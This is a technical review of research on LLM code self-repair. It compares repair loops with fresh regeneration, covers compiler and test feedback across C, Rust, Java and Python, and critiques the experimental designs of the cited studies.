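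Real faults seem to differ this much. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, had GPT-4 explain each failure twice, and sampled 25 repairs for each explanation. All were first repairs, so no effects could build up over successive rounds. A third of the 2,000 repairs passed. With the same one-in-three chance for every repair, nearly every set of 25 would have contained between 3 and 14 passing repairs. In fact, 45 of the 80 sets had at most 2, another 23 sets had at least 23, and only 12 fell in between.

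Some of this clustering comes from the explanation rather than the program, since a fault can seem hard to repair just because the first diagnosis was wrong. For four of the 40 programs, one explanation led to no passing repairs and the other to 24 or 25.

Repair success also depends on the type of error. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models eventually repaired about 77 percent of undefined-name errors but only about 45 percent of failed assertions, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer.

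### The rival explanation: failed code in the prompt

Returns may also fall because a model with its own broken program in the prompt keeps producing small variations on it, even if it would have chosen a better approach from a blank start. If so, the chance of fixing a given fault drops as failed attempts accumulate.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Take all the tasks that are still failing after three repair rounds, and continue each of them in several ways:

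- run round 4 as usual, with the whole history in the prompt;
- open a new conversation with only the latest program and its error;
- ask for a new program from scratch, with the failed one still in the prompt;
- ask for a new program from scratch, without it.

If the rate falls only because of which faults remain, dropping the history should make no difference. If old attempts do harm, the new conversation should do better than the usual round 4. Comparing the two from-scratch versions would show whether the failed program makes new ones more like it. All four arms have to use the same tasks, since comparing round 4 on the tasks still failing with round 1 on all tasks would reproduce the selection effect.

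The published tests don't fully follow this design, but some provide partial evidence. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn measured the repair rate in each round in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025), using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The rate fell roughly exponentially for all three. By the third attempt, GPT-4 Turbo was fixing almost no additional programs, while Qwen was still fixing some at the fifth.

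Their prompt and Arimbur's both kept only the most recent failed attempt, so a buildup of old attempts can't explain the decline in either study, although the latest attempt could still have had an effect. GPT-4's faster decline also fits the selection account, because a stronger model fixes the faults it can in the first round or two, and most of those left are ones it can't fix.

### The Debugging Decay Index and fresh starts

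Two of the same researchers turned the decline into a metric. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, ran 18 models on HumanEval for up to five repair rounds and fitted this curve to each:

```
E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)
```

E₀ is the first-pass rate, E(t) is the share of remaining failures solved at attempt t, and λ is the decay rate. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ is 0.77, so E(t) falls to about 46 percent of its previous value with each attempt. The curve also gives a stopping point, based on how far E(t) has fallen. It halves after ln 2 / λ attempts (0.9 for Phi-4) and falls by 80 percent after ln 5 / λ (2.1 for Phi-4).

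Thirteen of the 18 fits were excellent (R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was at least 0.9), one was good and three were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all 164 problems within about two attempts, so there were too few points to fit. The curve summarizes the data well. With Phi-4's fitted values, the success formula gives 92.8 percent after five repair rounds, compared with a measured 93.3 percent, a difference of less than one task.

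A good exponential fit is only weak evidence about the cause, though. The repair rates in the example with two kinds of fault (46, 30, 19, 13 and 11 percent over five rounds) also fit an exponential with an R² of about 0.99, even though no fault in that example became harder to repair.

E₀ is the pass rate of first drafts on all tasks, while every later point is a repair rate on failures only. Phi-4's fitted curve drops from 84 to 39 percent at the first step, so not all of that drop should be called a loss of debugging ability. Adnan and Kuhn probably read too much into the curve in their headline claim that most models lose 60 to 80 percent of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. A low λ isn't a sign of skill. Llama 2 7B had the lowest λ, though its fit was poor, and it solved 11 percent of the problems.

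Adnan and Kuhn also tested whether starting afresh improves repair. With nine models and a fixed budget of six attempts, they cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem. They tried restarting when the fitted curve had dropped by 50 percent and by 80 percent. Restarting solved more problems than uninterrupted repair in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and one fewer in each of the other two. Restarting at the 50 percent drop raised Llama 3.1 8B from 119 solved problems to 135 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 138 to 151, while restarting at the 80 percent drop raised Phi-4 from 153 to 158. Token use was similar or lower with restarts.

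A restart removes the history and the failed program and generates a new program, so the gain could come from any of these changes. Still, the gain shows that for small models on easy tasks, a new draft often helps more than a third or fourth repair.

### When to repair and when to start again

If each repair round uses c tokens and has a constant chance r of success, repairing until the program passes uses c/r tokens on average. If each new program uses g tokens and has a constant chance s of passing, generating programs until one passes uses g/s tokens on average. Repair therefore uses fewer tokens when c/r is less than g/s. The repair prompt has to include the failed program and its error, so c is often larger than g, and r must then be proportionally larger than s for repair to use fewer tokens.

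This simple comparison undervalues a restart, because a new program that fails can itself be repaired. The better unit is a whole cycle of one draft followed by some number of repair rounds. Take a first-pass rate of 25 percent, the repair rates from the example above, and equal costs for drafts and repairs:

| Repair rounds per cycle | Chance that a cycle succeeds | Average calls per cycle | Successes per call |
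|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.16 | 0.33 |

The best policy here is to repair once and then restart. A second repair has a 30 percent chance of success, compared with 25 percent for a new draft, but restarting is still slightly better because the new draft can be followed by a first repair, which is more likely to succeed. In general, another round is worth running only if its chance of success per token is higher than the average for the cycle so far.

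All of this assumes that the next draft is as likely to pass as the first. Usually it is less likely, for the same reason that repair rates fall. If a model passes half of its tasks with chance 0.9 and the other half with chance 0.1, its first-pass rate is 50 percent. But nine in ten of the tasks it fails come from the harder half, so a second independent draft of a failed task passes only 18 percent of the time. Drafts for the same task tend to fail together because they come from the same model and description. If the description is ambiguous or the model can't reliably use a library the task needs, each new draft is likely to go wrong in the same place.

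Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Regenerate, Debug*, measured this clustering with Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a 2026 Alibaba model. They took 27 kernels, small programs for Huawei's AI chips, that had compiled and run but produced wrong numbers. They discarded each kernel and generated a new one from the specification three times, without using earlier attempts. Of the 81 attempts, 21 passed (26 percent). If the successes had been independent, about 11 kernels would have failed all three times and no more than one would have passed all three. Instead, 16 failed every time and 4 passed every time. Three attempts solved 41 percent of the kernels, compared with the 59 percent expected under independence.

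Clustering lowers the value of a restart, but it doesn't necessarily make repair better, since a model often can't repair the tasks it can't write. Olausson and colleagues found that the two success rates rise and fall together, and they could not predict which approach would do better on a given set of problems.

### Comparisons on a fixed budget

Olausson and colleagues are usually cited for the sceptical view of self-repair. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, along with Meta's Code Llama 13B. Earlier work had mostly compared a repaired program with a single unrepaired one, which gave repair more attempts. Olausson and colleagues compared repair with generating the same total number of fresh programs and counting the task as solved if any of them passed.

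For GPT-4 on APPS, a set of competition and interview problems, ten drafts with one repair each (up to 20 programs) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. Two drafts with ten repairs each (up to 22 programs) had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh drafts. The best GPT-4 setting gained 8 percent over fresh drafts. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS, and only with many drafts. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same pattern. This check matters because the model also uses tokens to explain each failure. Repair looked somewhat worse when the model finished repairing one draft before starting another.

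These results suited 2023 models, whose repair rates were low. In the same study, only 11 percent of GPT-4's repairs on APPS passed. Arimbur's comparison on HumanEval covers newer models. It pits up to four repair rounds against five independent samples:

| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with five samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
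| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than sampling and becomes more competitive as models improve. The token comparison is doubtful because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampling totals appear to include all five samples for every task, even tasks that the first sample solved. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, Llama 3.3 70B would have needed roughly 70,000 to 80,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

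The difference in solved tasks is uncertain too. Repair ran at temperature 0 and sampling at 0.8, so the two methods differ in more than feedback. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B's first-pass rate varied between 81 and 84 percent over three runs with the same initial prompt. That is a spread of five tasks, which is larger than repair's four-task lead over sampling for this model. The results suggest that repair and resampling (generating new programs from the original task) were close on easy tasks and that the smallest model did better with fresh samples.

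SEIDR, a system that drafts, tests, explains, repairs and ranks programs, treats the choice between repairing a program and generating a new one as a tree search. It can repair a single program repeatedly, generate only new programs, or keep several of the best programs and generate several repairs of each. The original experiments, in *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023), used OpenAI's Codex on 25 programming problems, with up to 1,000 programs per problem. Keeping ten programs and writing ten new ones in each generation worked best, solving 19 problems in Python and 17 in C++. Generating only new programs did worse, and repairing a single program did worst. The researchers ran each setting only once, partly because OpenAI was withdrawing the model.

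A follow-up, *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025), repeated the comparison six times per setting with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Settings of 16 or below mostly did best, but no single value was best in every case. For most problems, the models either found a solution within the first 100 programs or never found one, as one would expect if some tasks are beyond a model's ability.

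The best way to divide a small number of repair attempts seems to depend on the model as much as on the task. *The Art of Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) allowed three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ten patches per Java bug, and compared seven ways of splitting them between parallel candidates and successive rounds. If a patch didn't compile, the model received the compiler's error; if it failed a test, the model received the test's source code. On 217 real bugs from the Defects4J collection, Llama 3.1 fixed 28 when it wrote all ten patches at once and 74 when it wrote two patches in each of five rounds. A version of DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on 1,000 bug fixes did better with all ten at once, fixing 97 bugs compared with 63 over five rounds.

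The researchers think fine-tuning made the models better at writing a first patch and worse at using feedback. Another reason to be cautious about the untuned models' gain is that the parallel patches came from beam search, which returns the model's most probable outputs without random sampling, and these tend to be nearly identical. On the easier of the two benchmarks, at least 80 percent of the untuned models' successes came from the first patch in the batch. Ten randomly sampled patches might have been a stronger baseline for judging repair.

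Some role-separated workflows already combine the two strategies. In *Blueprint2Code*, a debugging agent gets five rounds, after which the system drops the plan and starts again from the next-best one. Changing the plan is a sensible way to restart because the plan is one of the things that make failures cluster. On the evidence above, five rounds is probably too many before restarting.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

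In Adnan and Kuhn's data, Phi-4-reasoning, a model that generates a long chain of intermediate text before answering, gained more from repair than the ordinary Phi-4, mainly because it had more failures to fix. It gained 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for Phi-4, and its repair rate also decayed more slowly. But it started with 67 failures and repaired 36 of them (54 percent), while Phi-4 started with 27 and repaired 16 (59 percent).

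Many of those extra failures may not have been programming errors. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that the reasoning model's output was harder to parse. Arimbur similarly attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain, the largest among his seven models, to reasoning text that sometimes interfered with code extraction. A second attempt can easily fix a formatting failure, which raises the first round's repair rate without showing any skill at debugging.

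HumanEval can't settle the question for current models because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already solve all of its problems in early 2025. The best recent evidence is the repair half of the experiment by Sun and colleagues, which used much harder programs. Their repair agent tried each of the 27 failing kernels once and fixed 18. Three fresh attempts at each kernel solved 11 in total and used nearly nine times as many uncached tokens per success. Seven kernels were solved by both methods, 11 only by repair and 4 only by regeneration.

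The comparison favors repair in two ways. Sun and colleagues picked kernels that generation had already failed on, though that is when a workflow has to choose between repair and regeneration. The repair agent also had a store of known fixes for this kind of chip, and without it the agent fixed 13. A fairer comparison is between regeneration and the repair mode of CANNBot, the Huawei toolkit that also did the regenerating. The repair mode fixed 12 of the 27 kernels in one run, against an average of 7 for one regeneration, and used fewer tokens.

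A round in this system is a session of up to 240 model turns in which the agent can run its own diagnostics, so its limit of five rounds isn't comparable with five replies in a HumanEval loop. Sun and colleagues gave the system six rules for stopping early, for example when repairs kept going in the same direction without improving. With those rules and a related budget limit switched off, the agent still fixed 18 kernels and used 28 percent fewer tokens.

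## Experiments with and without compiler feedback

Most of the repair loops in the previous section returned runtime errors or failed tests. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) returned only errors from gcc, GCC's C compiler, to the models and compared the results with those of the same models without a compiler.

The 699 tasks come from RosettaCode, a website that collects solutions to the same problems in hundreds of programming languages. They range from printing a line of text to games and sorting algorithms. As a baseline, sixteen open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters each wrote one C program per task. In the other condition, gcc compiled the program, and if compilation failed, the model received its own code, the error message and a request to fix it. The loop ended when the program compiled or after five attempts (one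 draft and up to four repairs).

| Model | Compile rate, one attempt | Compile rate with gcc's errors | Failed drafts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 135M | 2.9% | 12.7% | 74 of 684 (11%) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% | 26 of 458 (6%) |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 73.7% | 159 of 343 (46%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% | 575 of 593 (97%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.7% | 98.3% | 99 of 110 (90%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 42 of 43 (98%) |

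The compile rate rose for all 16 models, by between 5.3 percentage points (Gemma 3 1B) and 79.4 (Qwen 3 4B). By the published counts, the loop recovered 2,132 of the 5,195 failed drafts, or 41 percent. The models that were best at writing C recovered nearly all of their failed drafts, while the smallest models recovered very few, so the usefulness of error messages depends heavily on the model. As in other repair loops, most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

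The result for Qwen 3 4B is doubtful evidence about the effect of error messages. Its second program shared almost no text with its first and differed by 338 lines on average, so the model was hardly editing a faulty program. Its recoveries more likely came from a change in formatting. The first prompt asked for code only, while the repair prompt also asked for a markdown code block, which the extraction program looked for. Qwen 3 models often print reasoning text before the answer, which can spoil the extraction, as it sometimes did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arimbur's experiment. Qwen 3 4B accounts for 27 percent of all the recoveries.

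The loop also gave models five attempts, compared with one in the baseline. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the baseline models revise their code five times without seeing gcc's errors. The first drafts differed between the two conditions by chance. Gemma 3 1B ended with 37 more compiling programs than its baseline, but 11 of those came from the first draft, before gcc had returned any feedback.

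### Similarity to a reference solution

Kjellberg and colleagues compared each program with the RosettaCode solution rather than running tests on it. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlapping text, and CodeBERTScore, which compares a neural network's numerical representations of the two programs. For most models these scores barely changed, and they concluded that the repairs had removed compile errors without altering what the programs meant.

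That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Similarity scores can't detect small errors that matter. MetaMut's faulty mutator produced `-(--a)` instead of `-(-a)`, a one-character difference that would barely change any of these scores. Correct programs can also look different from the reference, and the best ROUGE score for any baseline was only 0.413.

The researchers also checked three tasks by hand for every model, which gave 48 programs per condition. Without gcc, 12 programs were correct, 10 partly correct and 26 incorrect. With gcc, 16 were correct, 18 partly correct and 14 incorrect. The loop therefore produced 12 fewer incorrect programs but only four more correct ones. The numbers are too small for a reliable ratio, but they suggest that a rise in the compile rate overstates the rise in working programs.

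### Errors that gcc describes well and badly

The best-known figures from the experiment are a 75 percent fall in syntax errors and an 87 percent fall in undefined references, which are calls to functions that do not exist. Both figures cover only the tasks that improved most. Total failures on those tasks fell from 948 to 334, or 65 percent, compared with about 42 percent over all tasks. Selecting tasks by their improvement inflates the reduction in every category, so the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages.

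| Fault in the failed program | Fall on the most improved tasks |
|---|---|
| Undefined reference | 87% |
| Syntax error | 75% |
| No code in the reply | 67% |
| Program in another language | 44% |
| Explanatory text mixed with the code | 36% |

For syntax errors and undefined references, gcc's message gives nearly all the information needed for the repair, such as the line of a missing bracket or the name of the function it could not find. About two thirds of the undefined references came from a missing `main` function, which a model can add without changing anything else.

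gcc gives misleading messages for the last two faults. If a model writes Python, gcc parses it as C and reports a list of syntax errors, but correcting those lines would not help. The model has to infer from the whole list that it used the wrong language. Kjellberg and colleagues also found that models struggled with messages that contained several errors. The gain depended much less on the type of task than on the type of error, since neither the task's category nor the length of its description or solution predicted it.

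### Compiler output compared with "the code is wrong"

A repair round gives the model another attempt, the knowledge that its program failed, and the content of the feedback. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the content by keeping the faulty program the same and changing only the feedback. It used 572 Python functions from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions from real projects) and SWE-bench Verified (real bugs from GitHub). Some faults came from automatic edits, such as swapped operators, and others from language models. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each had one attempt at every repair. The table gives the average share of repairs that passed the tests.

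| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler output | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Test output | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| A bare statement that the code is wrong | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Review by an LLM that had not seen the solution | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Review by an LLM that had seen the solution | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
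| All of the above except the review without the solution | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% | 63.6% |

On average, compiler output did worse than a sentence with no details. But the "compiler" here is pylint, which checks Python code without running it and reports syntax errors, suspicious constructions and breaches of style. Python doesn't check types before a program runs, so most faults produce no message comparable to gcc's. If an edit turns `<` into `<=`, the function is still legal, and pylint may report nothing except a long line or a missing comment.

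One of the faulty functions called another function with too many arguments. The test output included a traceback that identified the mismatch, and the model fixed the call. Pylint's report listed some unused arguments, and the model dealt with those but left the bad call in place.

A report full of true but irrelevant complaints therefore probably does some harm. On the SWE-bench tasks, the repair rate was 8.6 points lower with the pylint output than with the bare statement. After three rounds, GPT-4o had still repaired fewer functions with pylint than with the bare statement on all three sets.

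Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the HumanEval and CoderEval tasks. The averages were within a point of the original, and test output again did best, followed by the bare statement. Individual results changed more. For example, GPT-4o's score with pylint on HumanEval fell from 82.7 to 77.4 percent, so a gap of two or three points between kinds of feedback means little.

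They then built a Java version that used the Java compiler, javac, in place of pylint. Java checks types before a program runs, and javac reports an error's location and the symbols involved. GPT-4o mini inserted one compile error and one logic error into each of 50 correct functions, then tried to repair them. It repaired 47 of the 50 compile errors when given javac's message and 46 when given the bare statement.

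A difference of one program is too small to show whether javac's messages help. The bare statement left only four programs unrepaired, so a better message could have repaired few more. About 92 percent of the inserted faults were syntax errors, which a model can often spot by rereading the code. The same model had also made the faults, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

The bare statement did well for other reasons too. The prompt in both studies already contained the faulty function, a description of its purpose and some of the surrounding code, and most of the functions were short. In the logic half of the Java test, dropping the description reduced the number of repairs only from 43 to 40 of 50, so the code alone often showed what the function was for. The researchers also sent the statement only for programs that had failed, so the model could rely on it.

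In Java, test output led to 41 repairs of logic errors, compared with 43 for the bare statement. Lalonde and colleagues suspect that the cause is the testing tool, JUnit 4, which reports little beyond the failure itself unless the test's author has written a message. Python's pytest usually prints the values involved. The amount of information in "test feedback" or "compiler feedback" therefore varies greatly with the language and the tool.

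Wrong advice led to fewer repairs than no advice. When GPT-4o mini reviewed the code in the style of a human developer, 39 of the 50 compile errors were repaired, significantly fewer than with either javac's message or the bare statement.

### Compile errors, crashes and wrong answers

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, sorted failures by type. They took 450 problems from the programming site LeetCode and kept the 32 that four models had failed most often. Each model could try each problem up to ten times in Python and in Java. The prompt contained all earlier attempts and their results. After a compile error or a crash, the model received the error message, and after a wrong answer, the failing test with the expected and actual output.

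| Failure | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | None occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Crash | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |
| Too much memory | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Zhang and Kothari conclude that syntax errors and crashes are far easier to fix than logic errors, but the Java crashes don't fit this pattern. Ten of the 17 came from GPT-4.1 mini, which fixed none of them. The table counts every failed attempt, so a few problems that the model failed repeatedly could account for all ten.

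Their definition of a fix also favours compile errors. A failure counts as fixed if the next attempt passes more test cases. A program that doesn't compile passes no tests, so the next version needs to pass only one, whereas a program with a wrong answer may already pass 99 percent of them.

With both languages combined, the reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) fixed 56 percent of wrong answers, and the others (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini) fixed 27 percent. For compile errors there was no visible gap: the reasoning models fixed 10 of 11 and the others 5 of 6. Totals from such small counts give only a rough picture, but it makes sense that a model needs less reasoning to act on a compiler message that gives the line and the cause.

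Compile errors made up only 17 of the 1,489 failures, so even perfect compiler feedback would change very little for models of this quality on short problems in Python or Java. This conclusion does not extend to Rust.

### Rust, where the messages are detailed and the errors hard

The Rust compiler rejects many programs that a C compiler would accept, because it enforces rules about which part of a program may use or change a piece of memory at any moment. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example in which a model strips the header from a message. A shorter function with the same fault looks like this:

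```rust
fn is_urgent(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];        // a view into msg, not a copy
    msg.drain(..4);             // deletes those characters
    tag.starts_with("HIGH")     // the view is still in use
}
```

Each line is reasonable by itself, but the code deletes characters that `tag` still refers to. For a conflict like this, rustc marks the line that creates the view, the line that changes the string, and the later line that still uses the view. Making `tag` a copy with `msg[..4].to_string()` fixes the error. A model could easily miss the conflict when rereading the code, so a detailed message can help more here than it does for a missing semicolon.

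*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) tests almost directly how much compiler error messages help a model repair its code. The experiment started from 81 compile failures by Qwen3-4B, a small model, in the first 100 C-to-Rust translation tasks. In one arm, the model saw rustc's message as a comment in the code and continued from there. In the other, the system made the failed continuation less likely but gave no message. Both arms started from the same failed state and allowed one repair. The message raised the success rate by 17.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 28), or 14 more of the 81 programs.

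This is the best evidence here that the content of a compiler message matters, apart from the benefit of an extra attempt. The experiment covered one small model and one repair, and success meant only that rustc accepted the code up to a set point. A stronger model might need the message less often or make better use of it.

In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) gave six models two rounds of feedback on programming problems in five languages. The models generally did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust, and the smaller open-weight models had particular trouble with Rust. Feedback consistently improved the correctness of the code, but the models received it after any incorrect result, not only after a compile error, so the gain can't be credited to compiler messages alone.

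In an ordinary repair loop, rustc runs only after the model has finished the file, so the model may have built many lines on an early mistake, and rustc returns all the resulting errors together. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues let rustc check the program while the model is still writing it. Their tool closes the open brackets of the unfinished code, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to rustc. The researchers proved a formal version of the method correct for a small Rust-like language, and in that version the placeholders cannot cause errors of their own.

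In the example, the conflict becomes unavoidable as soon as the model writes the dot after `tag`, and rustc can report it at that point. The researchers tested seven models on translating C projects into Rust and on writing code for recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, early feedback led to fewer compile errors and more correct programs than feedback on finished files. Both conditions used rustc's messages, so the gain came from sending them earlier and with fewer errors in each.

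*AdaTrans* (2026), a system for translating C into Rust, is based on the view that the compiler's error message alone is often not enough to guide a repair. Its example is error E0597, which rustc gives when a variable "does not live long enough". The message identifies the variable, but the programmer still has to choose between copying the value, moving it or restructuring the function. AdaTrans looks up the error code in a collection built around the 517 codes of one rustc version and adds a matching repair strategy to the prompt. For errors without a clear match, it uses a general template.

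Some tools for hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits, also rely on compiler feedback. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of them. AutoChip puts compile errors into the prompt, and RTLFixer also retrieves related information to repair errors in Verilog, a widely used hardware description language. These descriptions don't separate the effect of the error messages from the effect of trying again, so the case for compiler feedback in hardware design rests mostly on analogy with Rust and C.

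### Parallel programs

Models also often fail to produce code that compiles when writing programs that run on many processors at once. In *UniPar* (Bitan, Kadosh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B translated between ordinary serial code, OpenMP (which adds parallel instructions to languages such as C) and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips). After the first translation, a compilation agent had three attempts to compile the code and repair it using the compiler's errors. If the code compiled, an execution agent had three attempts to run it and repair it using the runtime errors. GPT-4o mini did all the repairs, whichever model had written the translation.

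The paper's main result is that the compile rate rose from 46 to 69 percent and the share of correct programs from 15 to 33 percent. Compiler feedback explains only part of this improvement. The lower figures are for GPT-4o mini with default settings, while the improved system also includes better settings and fine-tuning, which the researchers applied only to Llama. The comparison therefore seems to change the model as well.

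In a separate comparison, the two repair agents raised both rates for every starting model, though less for the fine-tuned one. Most of the improvement in the compile rate came with the first repair. Bitan and colleagues found that the compilation agent tended to fix one type of problem per round, so a program with two types needed two rounds. Even in the best system, more than half of the programs that compiled gave wrong results.

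### Building whole projects

Build errors in real projects often have nothing to do with the code, and come instead from problems such as a missing library or a command run in the wrong directory. For *Build-Bench*, Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents build 148 open-source C and C++ projects from source. The researchers started with a random sample of 385 projects and dropped those that human experts could not build. An agent writes a list of shell commands, runs them in a fresh Linux container, and revises them if they fail. It can also change the source code, but it mostly changes the commands.

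Zhang and colleagues counted a build as a strict success only if it produced every program file the experts had listed. The baseline was a single list of commands, with no chance to revise it.

| Model | One attempt | With build errors | With build errors and retrieved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% | 53.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% | 67.6% |
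| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% | 34.2% |

On the first attempt, the six models scored within seven points of each other. When they were given compiler errors to work from, they were up to 26 points apart, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than three times as much as GPT-4o. As in the C experiment, the models differed much more in how well they used the error messages than their first drafts suggested.

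In this comparison, the loop again gets more attempts than the baseline. The results also vary a lot between runs. GPT-4o with retrieved instructions scored 45.6, 54.7 and 58.8 percent in three runs. Differences of a few points in the table could be chance, but most of the gains from feeding back build errors are too large to explain that way.

The researchers also report that runs with more repair attempts succeeded more often, but three runs can't establish this. An agent that gives up early will have fewer attempts and fewer successes, and giving up too soon was a common failure. The most common failure was a missing package or a wrong version. The build error usually includes the package's name, but the agent often lacked the information to work out which version the project needed.

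### Errors that do not contain the missing fact

*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in a more controlled setting. In Java, a method can signal a problem by throwing an exception, an object that describes what went wrong. The researchers took 304 methods from 75 open-source projects, removed the code that throws exceptions, and asked models to restore it, given the stripped method and the tests that specify when it should throw.

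Their tool, ExCoder, adds facts about the project to the prompt, including the methods and variables available to the code, the ways to construct the exception, and the lines each test reaches. To see whether repair could replace these facts, they let Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B revise failed code for up to four rounds, using the compiler's output and the test errors. The table gives the share of attempts that passed all the developers' tests.

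| Prompt | No repair | Up to four repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Method and tests only | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| With project information | 85.9% | 96.0% |

Giving the model project information without any repair worked slightly better than four rounds of repair without project information. Repair added 10 points and project information added 12 to 13, and the two gains were nearly independent. Most successful repairs came in the first round. Later rounds fixed few of the remaining faults, mainly because compiler messages and test failures could not show the model what caused them.

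In one failed attempt, for example, the method had to report a server error, and the model called `result.getErrorMessage()` and `result.getErrorCode()`. Neither exists in the project, where the methods are called `getMessage()` and `getCode()`. When a method is unknown, javac reports that it cannot find the symbol and names the type it searched, but it does not list that type's methods. The model can only guess again, much as Mut4All's refinement agent did with deprecated C++ calls.

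Zhong and colleagues tested each kind of project information separately. The list of available methods and variables raised the pass rate from 73.4 to 81.5 percent, and the exception constructors raised it to 78.3 percent. Line coverage, exceptions already thrown in the tests and examples of normal behaviour did not raise it when the model had a single attempt. The useful information consisted of names that the model could copy into its code. The rest described the program's behaviour, from which the model would have had to infer the right condition.

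More information in the prompt is not always better. The failed attempt above came from the full ExCoder prompt, which left out the methods of local variables such as `result`. The researchers had tried including them, but results got worse overall because the model rarely needed them and they took space from more useful facts.

A "cannot find symbol" error on `result` identifies the one class whose methods the model needs, so a program could add just those to the next prompt. This is a good reason to retrieve information after an error and not before. CoCoGen, an earlier system that Kjellberg and colleagues describe, does this for Python projects. When its check fails, it uses the error message to search the project for relevant code, then asks the model to try again. Its developers found that compiler feedback helped by itself and that the gains peaked at the third round, but they tested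 only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Code Llama. Zhong and colleagues did not test retrieval triggered by an error, so how much it improves on a well-chosen fixed prompt is still unknown.

Success depends on the quality of the retrieved material as well as its timing. In Build-Bench, an LLM searched the project's documentation for build instructions before the first attempt. With o3-mini, this raised strict success from 48.0 to 63.1 percent, compared with 58.8 percent for a standard text search over the same kind of material and 68.2 percent when the agent was given the correct instructions. But for Qwen3 Coder 480B, the retrieval step reduced success from 57.4 to 34.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model specialised in code may be worse at understanding documentation.

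Newer models still benefit from project information. In the exception experiment, GPT-5 mini passed the developers' tests on 82.7 percent of attempts when given only the method and tests, and on 95.0 percent with ExCoder's additions, before any repair.

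## Experiments with and without separate roles

In most of the experiments above, the model that wrote the code also received the compiler's messages. A workflow can instead send them to a separate repair agent, or add a planner before the coder and a reviewer after it. Testing whether separate roles help requires keeping the model, budget and feedback the same and changing only the roles. Few experiments with code do this, and the most careful experiment of this kind uses mathematics and science problems.

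### Role-playing teams and their baselines

In 2023 and 2024 several research groups modelled teams of LLM agents on the staff of a software company. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, for example, agents play managers, designers, programmers and testers, and each passes its work to the next. Later systems had fewer roles, usually planning, coding and debugging. Their developers mostly compared the team with a single attempt by the same model, without repair, and the team usually did better.

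That comparison can't show why the team does better. As in many tests of self-repair, the team gets more attempts than its baseline, and it also sees the results of running its code. A gain over a single attempt therefore combines the effects of extra computation, feedback and separate roles.

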